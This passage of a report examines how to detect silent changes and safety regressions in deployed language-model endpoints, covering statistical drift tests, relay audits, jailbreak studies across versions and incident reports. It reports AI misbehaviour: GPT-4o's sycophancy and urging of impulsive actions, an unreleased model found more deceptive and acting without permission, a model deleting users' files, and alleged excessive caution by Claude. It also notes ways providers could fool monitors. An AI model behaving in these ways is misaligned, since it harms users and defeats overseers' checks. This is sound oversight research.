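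In live monitoring, they counted a change when this average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least another four. If replies are independent, chance alone will almost never satisfy that rule. But when a small change breaks an even tie so that the model always returns the same token, the distance is 0.5, exactly the threshold. A new model that gives entirely different answers brings the distance close to 1. The live rule is therefore better at detecting model replacements than the small changes for which border inputs are most useful.

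Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight changes. The provider Together AI's public changelog directly corroborates one of them, in which requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 were redirected to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Another changelog entry may explain two more. Eight changes in about 3.3 endpoint-years is a higher rate than log-probability tracking found. However, the researchers chose cheap endpoints and used a different rule, so the comparison doesn't show that changes became more common.

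Leshin and colleagues send the same prompts to every endpoint and collect what they call a behavioural fingerprint. Software converts each short reply into a vector. For each prompt, it then computes the energy distance between replies from two periods, which is twice the average distance between replies from different periods minus the average distances within each period. A permutation test on the sum of these energy distances over prompts gives a p-value for each new fingerprint. The monitor converts the p-values to e-values and accumulates them. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

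This method can detect gradual changes because the baseline stays fixed between alarms. But every p-value depends on the same baseline, so the accumulated evidence will appear stronger than it is unless the calculation accounts for this dependence.

Alarm rates for one open model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, differed widely between providers. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra set off an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, set off none. Alarms this frequent show that DeepInfra's service was inconsistent, but users can't use them to determine when it changed. In December, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a switch of hardware supplier after a machine failed.

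### Comparison with a trusted copy

An endpoint that never changes can still have served the wrong model from the start. If the model's weights are open, an outsider can run an authentic copy and compare the endpoint with it. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint once each and run each prompt 100 times on the local copy. They score each reply, on a logarithmic scale, by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens the reply's tokens rank.

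The endpoint's reply is then ranked among the 100 local replies. If both models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the 100 ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the endpoint's replies keep ranking among the most unusual tenth, the models or their settings differ. A Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared departures from an even spread and converts the result into a p-value.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) extends the comparison to closed models. A relay resells access to other companies' models, and a dishonest one may substitute a cheaper model. The researchers prompt the relay to pick from short lists of numbers, letters, colours or similar options, and compare its choices with those from an endpoint they trust. They run a separate chi-square test for each of five prompts, then combine the p-values, giving most weight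 to the smallest. A clear difference on one prompt can therefore be enough to flag the relay.

| Method | Compares with | Requests per check | Detection in controlled tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | earlier replies | 10 | ROC AUC of 0.92 |
| Border inputs | earlier replies | 15 | ROC AUC of 0.90 |
| Behavioural fingerprints | earlier replies | 800 | four of five kinds of change at the next check, the fifth after 18 |
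| Rank-based uniformity test | local copy | 100 | power area of 0.39–0.64 for 4-bit versions, 0.05–0.13 for 8-bit versions |
| Relay audit | trusted endpoint | 250 | over 99.5% correct decisions for each of four models |

The last column mixes different measures. A ROC AUC of 0.9, for example, would correspond to a detection rate of about 57 per cent, rather than 90 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent if scores with and without a change were normally distributed with equal variance. The fingerprint result is based on only a few interventions, and the change that was detected slowly was a small one, in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

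Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to a substitute model, from none to all, and averaged their test's power over that range. A test that could not detect the substitute would score 0.05, its false-alarm rate. Their test scored 0.049 for two of the three models stored at 8 bits per weight, so it was useless against that substitution. It scored between 0.86 and 0.90 for hidden instructions designed to make a model ignore its safety training.

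A rejection by any of these tests shows that behaviour differs, but the model may be the same. Miao and colleagues added a neutral persona, or a long neutral passage, to GPT-6 Sol's instructions without changing the model, and every audit rejected it. When Zhu and colleagues tried an older text-comparison test on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, it fired every time because the replies lacked a leading space. Restoring the space cut the detection rate to 21 per cent.

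### What an alarm says about safety

The same experiments by Zhu and colleagues give the most direct evidence that detecting a change does not establish harm. They trained two models further on 500 examples of either ordinary instructions or harmful questions and answers. The rank-based test detected a change from both kinds of training within the first pass through the data. It can't distinguish the harmless update from the harmful one because it measures only how much the replies differ from the original model's.

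Of the two confirmed live changes, one replaced a model and the other replaced hardware. Neither team reports a safety test from before and after, so their reports don't show whether safety changed. A drift alarm is still a reason to doubt older test results. If a hospital approved a chatbot after testing it in March and the endpoint changed in May, the March results no longer describe the system that patients are using.

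A service can change without triggering an alarm. In their paper on log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues argue that one short prompt can reveal many kinds of change because further training usually alters all the weights. That is plausible for the model, but a service has other parts. A provider may use a separate filter to block requests about weapons before they reach the model. If the filter fails, the reply to "x" and S both stay the same.

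Faults that affect only some requests are also hard to detect. If a faulty server handles 1 per cent of requests at random, 79 per cent of 24-reply windows contain no reply from it. A single reply from it shifts a window by only a twenty-fourth of the difference between the servers, which would rarely bring S above 1.0. A dishonest provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and send them to the old model.

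### Safety tests repeated across versions

Measuring harm directly requires repeating a safety test and judging the answers. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models and later to their successors. Half the prompts were text only, and half paired text with an image. Seventeen people rated the first set of answers and twelve rated the second, giving 82,256 ratings in all. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

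| Earlier and later model | All prompts | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19 → 27 | 30 → 26 | 9 → 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | 9 → 19 | 12 → 20 | 5 → 19 |
| Pixtral 12B, Large | 62 → 55 | 63 → 60 | 61 → 50 |
| Qwen VL Plus, Omni | 39 → 34 | 31 → 33 | 47 → 35 |

The whole increase for GPT came from prompts with images. A monitor that used only the text prompts would have recorded a small improvement.

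The results are less precise than the large number of ratings suggests, because each model answered each prompt only once and every text prompt had a counterpart with an image. Treating the 363 pairs as independent gives a rough 95 per cent interval of 2 to 14 percentage points for the GPT increase and 5 to 15 for the Claude increase. The falls for Pixtral and Qwen could be due to chance.

These intervals don't account for the change of raters. A stricter second group would make every later model look worse, although the falls for Pixtral and Qwen suggest that strictness isn't the whole explanation. Having the second group rate a sample of the old answers would have helped settle this. The statistical model of attack success did not fully converge, and the published figures are inconsistent. The text gives GPT-4o success rates of about 4 per cent for text prompts and 7 per cent with images,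 but the table gives 30 and 9 per cent. The study is reasonable evidence that a newer model can be easier to attack, but its exact percentages are unreliable.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. In one run per model, they gave harmful answers to 5.2, 5.2, 11.3 and 4.6 per cent of 400 plain harmful prompts. By a simple calculation, the rise in the third generation was 2 to 10 percentage points, while the difference between the second and fourth could easily be due to chance. When software evolved stronger attacks against each model, the rate rose by 14.7 points and then fell by 21.3, and both changes appeared in all three repetitions.

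Results for single categories were much less certain. In one category, the first generation's average was 26.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 33.4 points across the three repetitions. An earlier version of the paper reported a 100 per cent success rate for copyright in every generation because it counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. The automated judge classified most of those answers as not harmful, so part of the apparent safety problem came from the grading, as with the benchmark scores.

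*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) likewise found that resistance to attack sometimes rose and sometimes fell between versions, and differed by type of harm. All three studies compare models with different names, so they measure announced upgrades and can't show how often an unannounced change to the model behind a single endpoint makes that model less safe.

An operator could run such a test on a schedule and after every change alarm. Adversarial prompts produce harmful answers much more often than ordinary traffic does, so the test needs fewer labels than the some 30,000 required in the rare-harm calculation. By the formula for two equal windows, about 320 prompts per version give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise like Gemma's, from 5.2 to 11.3 per cent. The same chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 6 per cent would take about 8,100 prompts per version.

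Even a precise average may not show how easily a persistent user can get a harmful answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports low success rates when researchers send each unaltered prompt once, and substantially higher rates when they send it 100 times. One model might give a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time on every prompt, while another always gives one on 1 per cent of prompts and never on the rest. Both would average four harmful answers on a test with 400 prompts and one reply each. After 100 attempts at each prompt, the first model would have given at least one harmful answer on about 63 per cent of prompts, and the second on 1 per cent.

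## Incident reports of harmful changes in language models

Measuring an endpoint from outside can show that a service changed, but rarely whether the change did harm. When a change makes a deployed model worse, the provider sometimes publishes a report that describes the harm and traces it to a cause inside the company. The more detailed reports also describe which checks ran and what they showed.

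Three of the more detailed reports together cover seven changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software that serves its Claude models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes changes to its programming assistant.

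| Change | What changed | Share affected | Start to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | model weights | not given | about 5 days |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers, August 2025 | serving software | 0.8% of one model's requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 30 days, 42 for the full rollout on Anthropic's own platform |
| Corrupted output, August 2025 | serving software | not given | 3 to 8 days, depending on the model |
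| Faulty choice of tokens, August 2025 | serving software | not given | 9 to 18 days, depending on the model |
| Less reasoning by default, March 2026 | setting | most users | 34 days |
| Lost reasoning in resumed sessions, March 2026 | product software | not given | 15 days |
| Length limits on replies, April 2026 | hidden instructions | not given | 4 days |

None of the seven began with a change in what users asked, so an alarm on users' requests would have had nothing to detect.

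### The GPT-4o update

An OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour can endanger mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem with the model's behavior. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread user complaints before the withdrawal. OpenAI mentions user feedback and "internal signals" but doesn't specify which of them led it to withdraw the model.

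Before launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so it had to weigh the testers' impression against the good evaluation and A/B test results, and it decided to launch based on those results.

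A bigger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI judges these tests partly by how often users click thumbs up or thumbs down, and the update had added a training reward based on the same clicks. The company believes this reward helped weaken the signal that had limited sycophancy. A model trained to win approval tends to do well when tested on approval, and more users would only have made the misleading result more precise. OpenAI had no measure of how often the model agreed with people who were wrong. A drift alarm on the style of the replies might have fired, but it would only have shown that the model had changed, which OpenAI already knew.

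### Three serving faults at Anthropic

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's software began sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic among its servers made the fault much worse, and the share of requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 16 per cent two days later. About 30 per cent of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went back to the same server, so some users got repeated bad answers. The share never rose above 0.18 per cent on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

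The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English reply. The third fault sometimes dropped the most probable token. It appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. An older workaround had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround in late August.

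Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The number and persistence of the complaints led it to investigate in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. Its normal safeguards include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and releases to a small group first. The evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and the company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

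By a rough calculation, a benchmark would need about 62,000 questions per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fault when it affected 0.8 per cent of questions, but only about 180 when it affected 16 per cent. This assumes that the model normally answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and fails every question the fault affects, so its score would fall to 79.4 per cent in the first case and 67.2 per cent in the second. Anthropic could easily have missed the fault in its first weeks, but an ordinary benchmark should have revealed it at its peak if the questions had gone through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic's later promise to run evaluations continuously on its true production systems suggests that they may not have.

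The known scope of the incident grew during the investigation. In an early notice quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic described a 56.5-hour degradation of Opus 4.1 and said it had found the same issue in Opus 4. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for the incident, added Opus 3 on 12 September. The final account covers three separate faults and also includes Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5.

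### Three changes to Claude Code

In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown that the change would make answers slightly less intelligent but waits much shorter. The company accepted this tradeoff, then reversed the decision in April after users objected. The tests had detected the loss in quality, but Anthropic and its users disagreed about how much loss was tolerable.

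The second change contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working but lost the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and employees using the product all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

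The third change was an instruction to limit final replies to 100 words, unless the task required more, and text between steps to 25 words. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in weeks of internal testing. After complaints, it removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for two models. One bad result among many evaluations can be chance, though this is less likely when both models show the same drop. Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran or the uncertainty in the results. According to InfoQ (2026), the original tests were too narrow to detect a drop of this size. Reliably detecting a drop from 80 to 77 per cent, for example, would take about 2,900 questions per version.

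InfoQ also describes a user's audit of 6,852 session files. The user, Stella Laurenzo, found that Claude used to study code before changing it but had shifted to editing straight away. The symptoms she reported closely match the faults, although Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims. Her records covered the whole product. Anthropic says the changes did not affect its endpoint for developers, so a monitor sending fixed prompts there would have had no change to detect.

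### PSI for a reported share of requests

The 2025 routing fault is the only one of the seven incidents with a published share of affected requests, so it is the only one for which we can estimate whether a PSI alarm would have fired. Anthropic does not report running a PSI monitor, so the calculation below uses a hypothetical one.

Suppose the monitor sorts every output into "sound" or "faulty", and that 1 per cent of outputs are faulty in normal operation. If every affected request produces a faulty output, then at the peak the faulty share rises to 0.01 + 0.16 × 0.99 = 16.84 per cent, and

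$$\mathrm{PSI}=0.1584\,\ln\frac{0.1684}{0.01}-0.1584\,\ln\frac{0.8316}{0.99}\approx 0.47$$

which crosses both 0.10 and 0.25. The table repeats this for other normal shares and for the initial 0.8 per cent. The last column is for a monitor that sees only the affected requests. All of their outputs are now faulty, so the figures there skip the empty "sound" category, which would otherwise make PSI infinite.

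| Normally faulty | 0.8% of requests affected | 16% affected | Affected requests alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.018 | 0.84 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.47 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 0.0006 | 0.15 | 2.1 |

An alarm on all traffic would not have gone off at the initial share of affected requests in any row. If 1 per cent of outputs are normally faulty, PSI reaches 0.10 when a little over 5 per cent of requests are affected and 0.25 at about 10 per cent. With about 3,400 graded outputs per window, a significance test on the faulty share would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the initial fault, so a shortage of data does not explain why the alarm would miss it.

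The figures for the peak overstate how readily the alarm would fire. They apply to a single hour, which a weekly window would average with less affected hours. They also assume that every misrouted request gave a visibly bad answer. If only one in ten did, and 1 per cent of answers were normally faulty, PSI at the peak would be 0.015.

Monitoring only the affected requests would have worked from the first day, but nobody knew then which requests were affected. An operator could approximate this by computing the statistic separately for each group of servers. Even an alarm on each group's inputs might have been useful, because short requests were arriving at servers meant for long ones.

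Some faults are simpler to catch with a specific rule. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* traces reports of the company's coding model switching languages mid-sentence to a bug that affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. If 1 session in 10,000 normally contained such a switch, the bug would raise PSI to at most about 0.008. After its own language fault, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

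A trivial change can produce an equally small PSI. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. If 1 reply in 10,000 had contained the word before, PSI would be about 0.0002, the same as calculated earlier for the tripling of a rare harm. OpenAI later found that two-thirds of the mentions came from the 2.5 per cent of replies written in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which therefore had about 78 times as many mentions per reply as the rest. That concentration helped investigators find the cause, a training reward that favoured metaphors about creatures. But PSI for the Nerdy replies alone would have been only about 0.005, if they had also contained two-thirds of the mentions before the launch and their mentions had risen by the same 175 per cent. Splitting traffic into groups helps a PSI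 alarm detect a change only if the change affects a large share of the replies in some group.

### Gaps in the record

None of the three main accounts mentions an alarm with a fixed threshold on PSI or a p-value. They show that evaluations and user trials missed harmful changes, but not that a drift alarm was running and failed to go off. They also don't count the people harmed, even for GPT-4o, where the possible harm was most serious. Shorter statements give even less detail. In July, Willison (2026) quoted an explanation of why GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files, which refers to "a handful of reports" and gives no rate.

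Companies rarely publicize the harmful updates they stop before release, because they have no incident to explain. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* describes a recent exception, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go ahead without permission. Without a count of such cases, researchers can't use incident reports to estimate what share of harmful changes checks catch.

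User reports helped reveal all seven changes, but they also produce false alarms. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* describes users who accused Claude of sabotaging their work and cited its apologies as evidence. Anthropic denied any intentional sabotage and blamed mistakes or excessive caution. Drew Breunig, a company founder, pointed out that a model will nearly always apologise after a failed session, even if its decision was right. Users also have little reason to report some of the most dangerous changes, such as a model becoming more willing to help with a weapon, when they want that help.

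Some failures produce neither complaints nor monitoring data. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors talked to its models. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging, so a monitor that relied on those logs would have received nothing from these conversations. Comparing them with an earlier month would not have helped either, because the filters had been off there from the start. When Anthropic later searched the raw transcripts, it flagged 1,197 as high risk, most of them from its own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the company acknowledged that the discovery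 made it more likely that other problems remained unknown.
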